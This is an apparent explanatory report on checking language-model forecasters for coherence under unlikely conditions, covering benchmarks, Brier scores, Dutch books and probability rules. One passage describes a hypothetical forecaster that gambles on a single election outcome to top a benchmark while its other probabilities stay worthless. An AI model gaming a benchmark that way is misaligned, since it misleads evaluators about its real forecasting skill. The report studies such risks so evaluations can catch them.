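# Testing language model forecasters with questions about unlikely conditions

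## Language model forecasters and what calibration leaves untested

A language model forecaster is a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, that gives a probability for a stated event. Some forecasters rely on what the model learned in training. Most of the strong ones add software that searches the news, runs the model several times and combines the answers. People ask them questions they used to take to panels of human forecasters or to prediction markets, where traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens. Examples include who will win an election, whether a central bank will cut rates, and how many cars a company will deliver.

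The best systems now do about as well as the best people on ordinary questions of this sort. There is much less evidence on what happens when a user asks a forecaster to suppose something very unlikely and say what would follow. For example, a finance ministry may want to know how shares would fare if unemployment reached 15%, even though it thinks that unlikely. The forecaster's answer can sound sensible but be inconsistent with its other probabilities. Researchers can check for this without waiting for events, by asking several related questions and testing whether the answers follow the rules of probability. No published study seems to have done this at scale on real-world questions with conditions this unlikely. The closest work uses ordinary conditions or simulated worlds.

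### How the systems work and how accurate they are

Metaculus, a forecasting website that runs tournaments for people and for bots, has published how its in-house bots work. A program searches the internet for news on the question, then pastes the results into a prompt of about 30 lines, together with the background and the exact criteria for a Yes. The prompt includes a reminder that the world mostly changes slowly. Following its instructions, the model writes down how much time remains, what the outcome would be if nothing changed, and one scenario each for No and for Yes, then gives a percentage. The bot runs this prompt five times and submits an aggregate of the five answers. Some outside builders now do better with more elaborate systems. In the spring 2026 tournament, the best in-house bot finished 18th of 173.

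The longest-running comparison of language models with top human forecasters is the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, 2025) reports that each two-week round has 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are made by applying templates to data series, such as whether the Philippines will have more riots over a given month than its recent average. The other half come from prediction platforms, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The models are compared with superforecasters, people with records of unusual accuracy. In October 2025 the superforecasters still led, and a straight-line projection had the models matching them in November 2026.

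Language models seem to have reached parity with superforecasters earlier than expected. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, had a one-sided p-value of 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16.

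Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputed the claim within weeks. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work to clients, so it has a stake in the answer, but parts of its case are hard to dismiss. The institute last polled superforecasters in 2024 and extrapolates from there, a method it concedes grows less reliable with time. Those superforecasters also worked largely alone, without the discussion and updating that usually improve their forecasts. Models may also rely on other people's forecasts. Bastani and colleagues had found that when the prompt included market prices, GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated with them at 0.994.

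Metaculus avoids a stale human baseline by recruiting professional forecasters each season, and it hides their forecasts from the bots. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals led a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, which is far from statistically significant (two-sided p = 0.935). The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two teams gave to what happened. A lead of 0.26 is therefore roughly like giving the actual outcome a probability of 60.2% when the other team gave it 60.0%. In the second quarter of 2025 the lead was 20.03, which is roughly like 60% against 49%. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer 2026 round, so it is fair to say that the best bots are about as accurate as the best people, but the evidence doesn't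 show that they are more accurate.

### Probability, calibration and coherence

F(A) is the probability a forecaster states for an event A. If F(rain tomorrow) = 0.2, the forecaster gives rain one chance in five.

A *conditional probability* is the probability of one event among the cases in which another holds. Suppose it rains on 20 days out of 100, and on 15 of those 20 there is a traffic jam. The probability of rain and a jam together is 0.15, the probability of rain is 0.20, and the probability of a jam given rain is 0.15/0.20 = 0.75. In general, for any condition X with a probability above zero,

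P(Y given X) = P(X and Y) / P(X).

A probability conditional on X describes what else tends to be true when X happens, not what X would cause if somebody brought it about. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of a party that wins an election because the economy is already bad. A bad economy the following year is then more likely given the win, even if the party does no harm.

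*Calibration* is agreement between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives 20% to each of 50 events and about 10 of them happen, it is well calibrated at that level.

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Answering 0.5 to every question scores 0.25. In the October 2025 results from ForecastBench, superforecasters scored 0.081 and GPT-4.5, the best model then on the leaderboard, scored 0.101. Both scores are adjusted for question difficulty.

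A forecaster is *coherent* if a single probability distribution could have produced all its stated probabilities. For example, a forecaster that gives 0.7 to rain tomorrow must give 0.3 to no rain. If it gives 0.4 instead, it is incoherent whether or not it rains.

A bettor can make a guaranteed profit from a forecaster who bets at incoherent probabilities. Suppose at most one of two rival parties can win an election, and a forecaster gives each a 60% chance. At those odds, 60 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the first party wins, and likewise for the second. A bettor who sells the forecaster both tickets takes in $1.20 and pays out at most $1, for a profit of at least 20 cents whoever wins. A set of bets with a guaranteed profit is called a *Dutch book*. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, build on Bruno de Finetti's theorem that, for a finite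 collection of events, stated probabilities are coherent if and only if no Dutch book exists against them. For conditional probabilities, the bets must also be refunded if the condition fails. Checking for a Dutch book requires only the stated probabilities and the logical links between the events, not their outcomes.

Coherence does not guarantee accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. Nor does calibration guarantee coherence. Suppose a benchmark has one question per election, always about the party leading the polls, and such parties win 60% of the time. A forecaster that answers 60% to any question about any party is perfectly calibrated on this benchmark. But it also answers 60% when asked about the trailing party, so it loses 20 cents to the ticket seller at every election. Calibration doesn't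 detect this because it compares each answer with the outcome, not with other answers about the same election.

### An example with 15% unemployment

Let X be "US unemployment reaches 15% in 2027" and let Y be "the S&P 500 ends 2027 below where it began", the S&P 500 being the main index of large American companies' shares. An invented forecaster gives these answers in three separate sessions:

| Question | Stated probability |
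|---|---|
| Will X happen? | F(X) = 0.01 |
| Suppose X happens. Will Y happen? | F(Y given X) = 0.9 |
| Will X and Y both happen? | F(X and Y) = 0.001 |

The three answers are inconsistent, although each looks reasonable alone. Unemployment of 15% is unlikely, a slump that deep would probably push share prices down, and the two together are less likely than the first alone. However, the first and third answers determine what the second should be. Dividing F(X and Y) by F(X) gives an *implied conditional* of 0.001/0.01 = 0.1, but the forecaster gave 0.9 when asked directly how likely the market was to fall under that condition.

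At least one of the three answers must be wrong, but the arithmetic doesn't show which. If 0.01 and 0.9 are right, the joint probability should be 0.009, nine times the stated 0.001. If the joint probability is right, either 0.9 is far too high or X is much less likely than 1%. The 0.9 is less certain than it intuitively seems, because US unemployment came close to 15% in April 2020 and the S&P 500 still ended that year higher than it began.

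The second question in the table is an *extreme conditional query*, which asks for the probability of Y given an X to which the forecaster itself assigns a probability of 5% or less. Users are least likely to notice errors in the answers to such queries, and the usual scores are little help in finding them.

### Why headline scores miss the error

A conditional question is void when its condition fails. For example, if the condition is that unemployment reaches 15% and it stays below that, nobody learns whether 0.9 was a good forecast. If a researcher collects many such conditions, each with a true probability of 1%, they need to ask about 10,000 questions to get 100 that resolve. With 100 resolved questions, an observed frequency near 90% has a standard error of 3 percentage points, which is good enough for a rough calibration check. Ten resolved questions would usually be enough to distinguish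 a group of forecasts that should be 0.9 from one that should be 0.1, but getting ten still requires about 1,000 questions.

If all 500 questions in a ForecastBench round were conditionals of this kind, about five would resolve. Reaching 100 would take about 20 rounds, or 40 weeks, plus the wait for the outcomes. The questions would also need different conditions. If two hundred questions all suppose 15% unemployment in 2027, they will all resolve or all be void, so together they provide little more evidence than one question.

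Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) argue in *ForecastBench-Sim* that forecasts about unlikely conditions are hard to test because the real world has only one timeline, which contains few rare events. They instead ask about simulated worlds that they can replay a thousand times.

Even when a question about an extreme condition does resolve, a bad answer barely changes the forecaster's average score. Suppose the condition comes true, the market falls, and the forecaster had given a fall a probability of 0.1 when 0.9 was right. Its Brier score on that question is 0.81 instead of 0.01. In a benchmark of 1,000 questions, that raises the average by 0.0008, one twenty-fifth of the gap between GPT-4.5 and superforecasters in October 2025.

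A researcher could avoid void questions by scoring the joint question instead, since "Will X and Y both happen?" always gets an answer. But large relative errors in small probabilities barely change the Brier score. If the true joint probability is 0.009 and the forecaster gives 0.001, the expected addition to its score is the square of the difference, 0.000064. Giving 55% when the true probability is 60% adds 0.0025, about 39 times as much. A calibration chart that groups forecasts in steps of ten percentage points does no better, because it puts 0.001 and 0.009 in the same group.

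Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, make the same point with a set of questions that is half coin-tosses and half rare events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster that predicts the rare events perfectly but has no insight into the coin-tosses scores about 0.125. One with no insight into the rare events, but enough skill to lower its score on the coin-tosses from 0.25 to 0.15, scores about 0.10 and ranks higher. Choosing forecasters by average Brier score therefore hardly selects for skill with rare events.

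A model's accuracy score reveals very little about how large its incoherence is. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models for the chance that a stock's next-day return would fall in various ranges, then measured incoherence as the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee against each model's answers. That profit ranged from about 0.002 per dollar staked against GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to about 0.2 against Mistral Small 3.2, while Brier scores on the same questions ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The two rankings mostly agreed (a rank correlation of 0.91), so accuracy does give some information about which models are more coherent. The study covered everyday market moves and didn't directly test conditions with a 1% chance.

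### Other reasons for care with forecasting scores

Paleka and colleagues' warnings go well beyond the Brier score, and several of them matter for conditional questions. Calibration can reward a forecaster for being uninformative. Picture 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster that gives each of them 1% is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed one gives 10% to each of five front-runners, the eventual pope among them, and about 0.5% to each of the rest. Its calibration is worse, since one success in five is 20% and not 10%, although its forecast is plainly more useful. (The Brier score gets this case right, at about 0.0085 against 0.0099.)

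Leaked answers can also make these tests unreliable. To avoid a long wait, researchers often test models on questions about the recent past and try to withhold everything after a chosen date. Paleka and colleagues found that this often fails, because search engines return pages with wrong dates and models have information about some events after their official training cutoff. The choice of questions can also reveal the answer. "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" was an open question in 2021, but a forecaster that has information that its answer will be graded in 2025 can rule out "yes", since she would have turned 100 in 2026. Leakage would make a forecaster look too good on a test of coherence as well. Andrews and Sarkar note that a model that had memorised the outcomes would show no incoherence at all.

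The third worry is copying, and GPT-4.5's use of market prices is a clear case. Conditional questions give a forecaster less to copy. Alexander notes that prediction markets have been slow to offer them, partly because of the refunds and partly because such questions attract fewer customers. A forecaster that relies partly on market prices for its accuracy would lose that help when a user asks it to suppose 15% unemployment.

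Benchmarks can also reward forecasters that gamble. Paleka and colleagues imagine a set of questions about 2025 that mostly depend on who wins the 2024 US presidential election. An honest forecaster estimates the probability of each answer under each possible winner and averages the two. A gambler treats one winner as certain and gets an excellent score half the time. When many models compete, the top-ranked one may simply have guessed the election right. Its probabilities for what would have happened if the other candidate had won could be worthless, and no outcome would show it. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current models behave this way. They recommend testing over several separate periods and reporting calibration and a logarithmic score alongside the Brier score.

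### Early evidence on conditional questions

There is little direct evidence that accuracy on ordinary questions fails to carry over to questions about unlikely conditions, and what exists is second-hand. Alexander, who spoke to people at the Forecasting Research Institute in November 2026, reports that the institute had tested this about a year earlier. Models at the time did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they did not fully understand what a conditional was. He gives no figures and does not say how unlikely the conditions were.

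Models have improved a great deal since then. The experts Alexander spoke to expected conditional forecasting to improve gradually as models become more capable, rather than all at once. They thought models were still behind top superforecasters on such questions and would not guess how models compared with an average smart person. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, says current systems have learned that probabilities add up to 100% but still occasionally fail to "apply probability correctly".

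Preseen and two of its competitors, FutureSearch and Mantic, already offer conditional forecasts as a feature. The institute is still preparing a benchmarking experiment on conditional questions, with results due in a few months.

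## Which probability rules can expose an error about an unlikely condition

The rules of probability connect a conditional forecast to many other forecasts, which gives several ways to test it. Some rules that reveal a large error when the condition has a 50% chance reveal almost nothing when it has a 1% chance. The comparison below is mostly arithmetic from the axioms of probability, with invented numbers. The few relevant experiments used ordinary conditions.

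The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives three axioms of probability: no probability is below 0, anything certain has probability 1, and the probability that one of several mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their probabilities. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) points out that a single linear program, a standard kind of optimisation, can check a set of stated probabilities against everything the axioms imply. If the answers pass, no further test of the same answers can show that they are incoherent.

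A researcher who uses this program still has to choose among rules, because someone must decide which questions to ask and how to measure a mismatch. The program works only with the answers to the questions the researcher asked. It also measures inconsistency as a betting profit, which can be tiny even when a conditional forecast is badly wrong.

### Total probability

The chance of Y is an average of its chance with X and its chance without X, weighted by how likely X is:

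F(Y) = F(Y given X) × F(X) + F(Y given not X) × (1 − F(X)).

Suppose F(X) = 0.01 and F(Y given not X) = 0.30. Then F(Y) should be 0.297 if F(Y given X) is 0, and 0.307 if F(Y given X) is 1. Any other value of F(Y given X) puts F(Y) between those two numbers, so when a forecaster's F(Y) is about 0.30, almost any value of F(Y given X) is roughly consistent with its other forecasts.

The rule is a weak check on F(Y given X), as solving for that value shows. With the same two numbers, an F(Y) of 0.30 implies that F(Y given X) is 0.3. An F(Y) of 0.31 implies 1.3, and an F(Y) of 0.29 implies −0.7, neither of which is a possible probability. Changing F(Y) by one percentage point changes the implied F(Y given X) by 1, the full range of a probability.

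The rule still tests F(Y given not X). X almost certainly won't happen, so assuming that it doesn't should barely change the probability of Y. A forecaster that gives 0.30 to Y and 0.40 to Y given not X is therefore incoherent, whatever probability it gives to Y given X. This error is worth detecting, but it is separate from an error in F(Y given X).

Even with ordinary conditions, a forecaster can satisfy the total probability rule by answering 50% to every question, as Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) note in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They tested language models on ten rules and compared each model's violations with its Brier score. On questions from prediction platforms, violations of the total probability rule correlated at only 0.20 with the Brier score, against 0.92 for the product rule. On questions generated from news articles, the figures were −0.11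 and 0.71. A second way of scoring violations raised the 0.20 to 0.77, so the contrast depends partly on the measure. The study also covered few models, and better models tend to be both more accurate and more consistent.

### The product rule

The unemployment example broke the product rule:

F(X) × F(Y given X) = F(X and Y).

With the answers in that example, the left side is 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009, nine times the 0.001 on the right. A bettor can use this mismatch to guarantee a profit with three trades at the forecaster's prices. In the table, the conditional ticket pays $100 if X and Y both happen, and the bettor refunds its price if X doesn't happen.

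| Bettor's trade | Price | If X and Y | If X but not Y | If not X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a $100 ticket on X and Y | −$0.10 | +$100 | 0 | 0 |
| Sell a $100 ticket on Y given X | +$90.00 | −$100 | 0 | −$90 |
| Sell a $90 ticket on X | +$0.90 | −$90 | −$90 | 0 |
| Total | +$90.80 | −$90 | −$90 | −$90 |

The bettor takes in $90.80, pays out $90 whatever happens, and keeps 80 cents.

If the stated conditional is too low instead of too high, the bettor reverses all three trades. Write c for F(Y given X). The bettor sells a $1 ticket on X and Y, buys a $1 ticket on Y given X, and buys a ticket that pays c if X happens. The profit in each case is:

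- If X and Y happen: F(X and Y) − 1 + (1 − c) + c(1 − F(X)).
- If X happens without Y: F(X and Y) − c + c(1 − F(X)).
- If X fails: F(X and Y) − cF(X).

All three simplify to F(X and Y) − cF(X). Since F(X and Y) is F(X) times the implied conditional, this means that

guaranteed profit = F(X) × (implied conditional − stated conditional),

and with the trades reversed the sign changes. A gap of 0.8 between the two conditionals therefore earns 0.40 per $1 ticket when F(X) is 0.5, but only 0.008 when F(X) is 0.01. The forecaster's error about Y given X is equally large in both cases.

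This argument goes back to de Finetti, and the version in Jeffrey's *Subjective Probability* (2004) makes it easier to see why the profit shrinks. A conditional ticket pays the same as a package of two tickets, one that pays if X and Y both happen and one that refunds the conditional ticket's price if X fails. In the example, the conditional ticket costs $90. The package costs $89.20, which is $0.10 for the joint ticket plus 99% of $90 for the refund. The same refund makes up nearly all the value of both the conditional ticket and the package, so their prices can't differ by much.

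The probability of the condition also scales the loss when a forecaster would change its answer after learning that the condition is true. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* describes a betting strategy that Paul Teller published in 1973 and credited to David Lewis. It guarantees a loss for anyone who gives Y one probability when supposing X and would give it another after learning that X is true. The loss is the probability of X times the difference between those two probabilities. For example, a forecaster might give 15% unemployment a probability of 0.01. If it gives Y a probability of 0.9 when asked to suppose 15% unemployment, but would give 0.1 once the unemployment figures confirmed it, it again loses only $0.008 per $1 ticket.

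These sums are small enough to be hard to distinguish from ordinary inconsistencies. The tickets in the example have a combined face value of $290, so the profit is about 0.0028 per dollar staked. Andrews and Sarkar found a similar figure, 0.002, for their most coherent model, though it reached 0.01 or more on 6 of the 100 combinations of stock and date. They didn't use conditional bets, so this comparison extends their measure beyond what they tested. Still, by that measure, a forecaster could give almost completely contradictory answers about a condition with a 1% probability and look nearly as coherent as their best model.

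A better way to use the product rule with unlikely conditions is to compare the ratio of its two sides. A forecaster that states 0.9 where its other answers imply 0.1 shows the same ninefold mismatch at any F(X). Taking ratios doesn't rescue the total probability rule. With F(X) at 0.01, the same error changes the total from 0.298 to 0.306, a difference of 3%. (The logarithmic profit measure that Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues use is also more sensitive near 0 and 1 than a profit on fixed-price tickets.)

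The drawback of using ratios is that they depend on very small answers. If F(X) is 0.01, a change in F(X and Y) from 0.001 to 0.002 doubles the implied conditional, and a forecaster that rounds to whole percentages can't express either number. Joint questions may also be harder for models to answer. In a test with pairs of stocks, Andrews and Sarkar found that adding questions about both stocks together raised the guaranteed profit by an average of 0.0024 per dollar staked. Adding questions can never lower this measure, but a separate comparison with equal numbers of questions also found more incoherence where the events had richer logical connections. So when a model's answers violate the product rule, the error may be in the joint answer.

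One version of the test doesn't require a conditional question. It checks that F(X and Y) doesn't exceed F(X), because X and Y can't both happen unless X does. If a forecaster gives 15% unemployment a 1% chance, and 15% unemployment with a market crash a 2% chance, its implied probability of a crash given 15% unemployment is 2, which is impossible.

### Rules inside the condition

The axioms also apply to the answers a forecaster gives while supposing X. This leads to several checks in which every question starts with the same condition:

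- F(Y given X) and F(not Y given X) must add up to 1.
- If the possible outcomes are a fall of more than 20%, a smaller fall and no fall, the three probabilities given X must add up to 1. The same goes for any other *partition*, a list of outcomes of which exactly one will happen.
- A fall of more than 20% given X can't be more likely than a fall of more than 10% given X.
- F(Y and Z given X) must equal F(Y given X) × F(Z given X and Y). This is the *chain rule*.

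None of these checks requires F(X) or a tiny joint probability, so the answers are usually large enough that rounding matters much less. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues test a version of the chain rule that starts from F(X) and ends with the probability that X, Y and Z all happen. With a 1% condition, both sides of that equation are at most 0.01. If every probability is conditional on X instead, an error is easier to see. For example, a forecaster who gives 0.6 to Y given X and 0.5 to Z given X and Y should give 0.3 (0.6 × 0.5) to Y and Z given X, so an answer of 0.1 is clearly inconsistent.

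But betting profits still shrink as F(X) shrinks. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.7 to Y given X and 0.5 to not Y given X, a total of 1.2. A bettor sells it a $1 ticket on each at those prices. If X happens, the bettor pays out $1 and keeps $0.20. If X fails, the bettor refunds the full $1.20. *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* (2018) calls this an "almost-Dutch book", in which the losing side might lose money and cannot gain any.

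To guarantee a profit, the bettor also sells a ticket that pays $0.20 if X happens. The ticket's price is $0.20 × F(X), which is the bettor's profit whether or not X happens. At F(X) = 0.01, a total of 1.2 therefore earns the bettor only $0.002 per $1 ticket. By comparison, a forecaster that gave 0.7 and 0.5 to an ordinary event and its opposite would lose $0.20.

There is a good case for scoring errors of this kind as if X held, so that a total of 1.2 counts as an error of 0.20 whatever F(X) is. A finance ministry that asks about 15% unemployment already allows for its unlikelihood when deciding how much to spend on preparing. It needs a sound description of what would follow. Multiplying each error by F(X) would discount for the unlikelihood a second time. It would also let a forecaster reduce its penalty for an inconsistent answer by lowering the probability it gives X.

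The main argument for keeping the factor is that a bettor can't guarantee a profit of more than 0.002. But forecasters aren't placing bets here, and the size of the profit need not measure the size of the mistake. Jeffrey describes talk of being fleeced as just a way of dramatising an inconsistency. A researcher might reasonably keep the factor to estimate the expected loss from relying on a forecaster across many conditions, likely and unlikely. Keeping it makes less sense for testing extreme conditional queries.

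However, checks inside the condition test only whether the answers given X fit together, not whether they fit the forecaster's unconditional forecasts. The forecaster in the unemployment example could pass by giving 0.9 to a fall in the S&P 500 and 0.1 to no fall. It could also pass with a detailed, consistent account of a slump that its unconditional forecasts contradict. To catch that contradiction, a researcher needs a rule that connects the conditional answers to the unconditional ones.

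### Bayes' rule in odds form

The product rule is one such connection, but it requires a good estimate of F(X). Bayes' rule offers another that doesn't. Take two possible causes of X, A and B. By the product rule, F(A given X) equals F(A) × F(X given A) / F(X), and the same holds for B. Dividing one by the other cancels F(X):

F(A given X) / F(B given X) = [F(A) / F(B)] × [F(X given A) / F(X given B)].

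Let X again be 15% unemployment, A a severe new pandemic, and B a banking crisis without a pandemic, so that A and B can't both happen. Suppose a forecaster gives these answers:

| Question | Stated probability |
|---|---|
| Pandemic, F(A) | 0.02 |
| Banking crisis without a pandemic, F(B) | 0.10 |
| 15% unemployment given the pandemic, F(X given A) | 0.20 |
| 15% unemployment given the banking crisis, F(X given B) | 0.01 |

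A banking crisis is five times as likely as a pandemic, but a pandemic is 20 times as likely to push unemployment to 15%. Given 15% unemployment, the odds of a pandemic against a banking crisis must be 4 to 1. Answers of 0.4 for a pandemic and 0.1 for a banking crisis would satisfy this rule, and so would 0.8 and 0.2, since the rule doesn't limit the probability left for other causes.

A forecaster that answers 0.3 for the pandemic and 0.5 for the banking crisis fails because its odds of 0.6 to 1 are too low by a factor of almost seven. Changing the pandemic answer alone can't fix this, since with the banking crisis at 0.5, the pandemic would need a probability of 2. The mistake looks like a familiar one in human reasoning, in which people pick the more common cause and neglect how rarely it has the effect.

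Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues left out a separate check for Bayes' rule because their other rules already cover conditional probabilities. Logically they are right, since Bayes' rule follows from the product rule. With unlikely conditions, however, those other checks all involve the probability of the condition, while the odds form compares numbers that are usually larger. The forecaster's answers imply joint probabilities of 0.004 for a pandemic with 15% unemployment and 0.001 for a banking crisis with it. A bettor who exploits the failure by trading conditional tickets of up to $1 against those prices can still guarantee a profit of only $0.0034. As with the product rule, the ratio is a better measure of the failure than the guaranteed profit.

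The check also has weaknesses. It takes six questions, and the pandemic, at 2%, is itself an unlikely condition, so the error may be in F(X given A). The result is also sensitive to small likelihoods. If F(X given B) were 0.02 instead of 0.01, the required odds would fall from 4:1 to 2:1. The test is most reliable with causes that make X fairly likely, such as the pandemic here. A forecaster that answers 0.5 to everything would pass this check, as it passes total probability, but it would fail the product rule because 0.5 × 0.5 isn't 0.5.

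### Conditions with probability zero

A forecaster may also give X a probability of exactly 0. Then F(X and Y) must be 0 too, and the implied conditional is 0/0, which is undefined. Because zero times anything is zero, the product rule holds for any probability the forecaster gives Y given X, and total probability doesn't limit that number either. Without some further rule, a forecaster could avoid both tests by giving X a probability of 0.

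A forecaster that gives an event such as 15% unemployment a probability of 0 has usually rounded its answer or been overconfident. If it bet according to that probability, it would be willing to give away tickets that pay out if the event happens, so it could lose money but never gain any. *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* uses such bets, called almost-Dutch books, to argue that only impossible events should get probability zero.

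But an event with probability 0 isn't always impossible. Hájek (2003), in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, gives the example of a point chosen at random from the surface of a perfectly round Earth. The equator has no area, so the probability that the point lies on it is 0. Yet if the point is on the equator, the chance that it is in the western hemisphere is surely 1/2. A mathematician could calculate this number by taking thinner and thinner strips around the equator, but only with the right strips. Strips that are wider in the west than in the east can give an answer above 1/2.

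Hájek concludes that the ratio P(X and Y)/P(X) constrains conditional probability but does not define it. The constraint applies when both probabilities exist and P(X) is above zero. Jeffrey makes a similar point with a coin that may or may not be tossed. People can say that heads has a 1/2 chance given a toss without having any probability for the toss. If that is right, a direct answer about Y given X can be a separate judgement that isn't derived from the ratio, and a disagreement between the two is no reason to assume that the direct answer is the wrong one.

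Karl Popper, Alfréd Rényi and others wrote axioms that start from conditional probability and treat an ordinary probability as a probability given something certainly true. Popper's multiplication axiom is the chain rule from the previous checks, and the product rule is the special case in which its condition is certain. These axioms are useful for testing because the rules inside a condition still apply when F(X) is 0, so a forecaster that gives 0.7 to Y given X and 0.5 to not Y given X is still wrong.

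These axioms don't link the answers given X to the other answers. *Mixing and matching conditional probabilities* (Pruss, 2015) shows that taking the probabilities for zero-probability conditions from one coherent system and the rest from another still gives a coherent system. A betting argument can't supply that link. *Conditional Probability and Dutch Books* (Döring, 2000) proves that no set of axioms can be backed by a Dutch book theorem if it both allows possible events to have probability zero and constrains the probabilities conditional on those events.

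In *Conditional Probabilities*, Easwaran thinks some of Hájek's cases are less of a problem than they appear. If a coin has landed heads and someone has completely ruled out tails, Easwaran sees no clear meaning in a probability given tails, and no use for one. People can sensibly discuss who killed Kennedy if Oswald didn't, but only because they might be wrong about Oswald. Easwaran finds other zero-probability cases convincing, though. His point suggests that when a forecaster gives X a probability of zero in a question about the economy or politics, the researcher should check whether the zero means that X is truly impossible. If it doesn't, the researcher should ask for a more precise number.

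### Comparing the rules

When a condition X has a 1% chance, the most useful combination is a set of consistency checks among forecasts that assume X, scored as if X held, and the product rule in ratio form. The Bayes check is worth the extra questions when X has two clear rival causes, but the law of total probability adds little.

The table compares the rules on the errors worked through above, plus a forecaster that gives 0.6 to a fall of more than 20% and only 0.5 to a fall of more than 10%. The total probability row uses F(Y given not X) = 0.30. Each cell shows the guaranteed profit with tickets of up to $1, followed in brackets by how many times larger one side of the rule is than the other. The Bayes figures don't change because the Bayes rule doesn't use F(X), and the six answers it does use stay the same.

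| Rule | Questions needed | Error | F(X) = 0.5 | F(X) = 0.05 | F(X) = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total probability | 4 | Conditional of 0.9 stated, 0.1 implied | 0.40 (3.0) | 0.04 (1.14) | 0.008 (1.03) |
| Product rule | 3 | Conditional of 0.9 stated, 0.1 implied | 0.40 (9) | 0.04 (9) | 0.008 (9) |
| Complements or partition, given X | 2, or one per outcome | Sum of 1.2 | 0.10 (1.2) | 0.01 (1.2) | 0.002 (1.2) |
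| Nested thresholds, given X | 2 | 0.6 where the limit is 0.5 | 0.05 (1.2) | 0.005 (1.2) | 0.001 (1.2) |
| Chain rule, given X | 3 | 0.1 stated, 0.3 implied | 0.10 (3) | 0.01 (3) | 0.002 (3) |
| Bayes' rule, odds form | 6 | Odds of 0.6 stated, 4 implied | 0.0034 (6.7) | 0.0034 (6.7) | 0.0034 (6.7) |

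## Writing and asking questions with unlikely conditions

Answers that break a probability rule count against a forecaster only if they were all about the same events. Loosely worded questions can produce a mismatch even when the forecaster has made no mistake, and this happens more easily when the condition is unlikely. There seems to be no published procedure for writing questions with unlikely conditions, so most of the advice below is derived from the probability rules and illustrated with invented numbers. Studies of related tasks help to show where forecasters are likely to go wrong.

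### Choosing the condition

The condition X should be unlikely by the forecaster's own estimate, possible, precisely defined and relevant to the outcome Y.

To find conditions that the forecaster rates as unlikely, a researcher can ask it for F(X) and keep each X that gets 5% or less. They should then ask for F(X) again in a new session and use only that second answer in the test. Answers vary between sessions, so some conditions pass the cut-off because one answer happened to be low. Suppose a forecaster's answers for X range from 4% to 8% and average 6%, while F(X and Y) is 3%. The average gives an implied conditional of 0.5, but the 4% answer that got X selected would give 0.75.

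Precise definitions matter even though the test doesn't wait for outcomes. "Unemployment reaches 15%" could refer to a single month or to the average for the year, and the first is much more likely. If the forecaster interprets it differently in two sessions, its answers will conflict even if each is sensible.

Relevance is harder to judge. For their consistency checks, Paleka and colleagues had a language model combine existing forecasting questions into new ones. Some combinations are absurd, such as whether SpaceX will be worth $200 billion by 2030 given that Sri Lanka's rice production grows 40% by 2040. Nobody could settle that condition until ten years after the outcome. To avoid such combinations, they had a language model score 2,000 combinations for relevance and kept the top 200 for each check. Another model call rejected sets of questions that lacked the intended logical relationship.

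This filter works for ordinary conditions but could leave very few that are very unlikely. Suppose X has a probability of 5% or less in 200 of the 2,000 combinations. If the relevance scores are unrelated to rarity, about 20 of those will pass. If a rare condition is half as likely to pass as an ordinary one, about 10 will. Those that pass would also tend to have an obvious link to the outcome, which probably makes them the easiest. A researcher can avoid the shortage by grouping the conditions into ranges of F(X) and then picking the most relevant in each range. Some irrelevant pairs are also worth keeping, to check whether even irrelevant text changes the forecaster's answers.

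### Adding an ordinary condition for comparison

Language models also break the product rule when conditions are ordinary. In tests by Paleka and colleagues, OpenAI's o1-mini broke it by more than a set threshold on 41% of the question sets built from prediction platforms and 66% of those built from news articles. The threshold was about as strict as one that flags a forecaster for giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. So if a newer model fails on a question about 15% unemployment, the unlikely condition may not be the cause.

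To find out, the researcher can also ask about the same outcome under an ordinary condition, W, such as "US unemployment is higher in December 2027 than in December 2026", which has a probability near one half. If the forecaster's direct and implied answers disagree by a factor of nine under X but agree under W, something about X is causing the disagreement. If they disagree equally under both, the forecaster has a general problem with conditional questions.

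Even then, X and W differ in more than rarity. Unemployment of 15% is also dramatic, and the forecaster's training data contain few examples of it. A third condition can help show which of these differences causes a failure. An unemployment rate exactly 0.7 percentage points higher in December 2027 than a year earlier might have a probability of about 3%, but a world in which it happens would be ordinary. A forecaster that handles this condition well but fails on 15% unemployment probably has trouble with unfamiliar situations, while failing on both probably indicates trouble with small probabilities.

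### Observing X, causing X and imagining X

A forecaster might be asked, "If the Federal Reserve cuts interest rates by three percentage points at one meeting, will share prices fall that month?" The Federal Reserve would almost certainly make such a cut only in an emergency, so anyone who learned of it would infer that something terrible had happened and expect shares to fall. But someone advising the Federal Reserve might want to know what the cut itself would do, and cheaper borrowing usually pushes share prices up.

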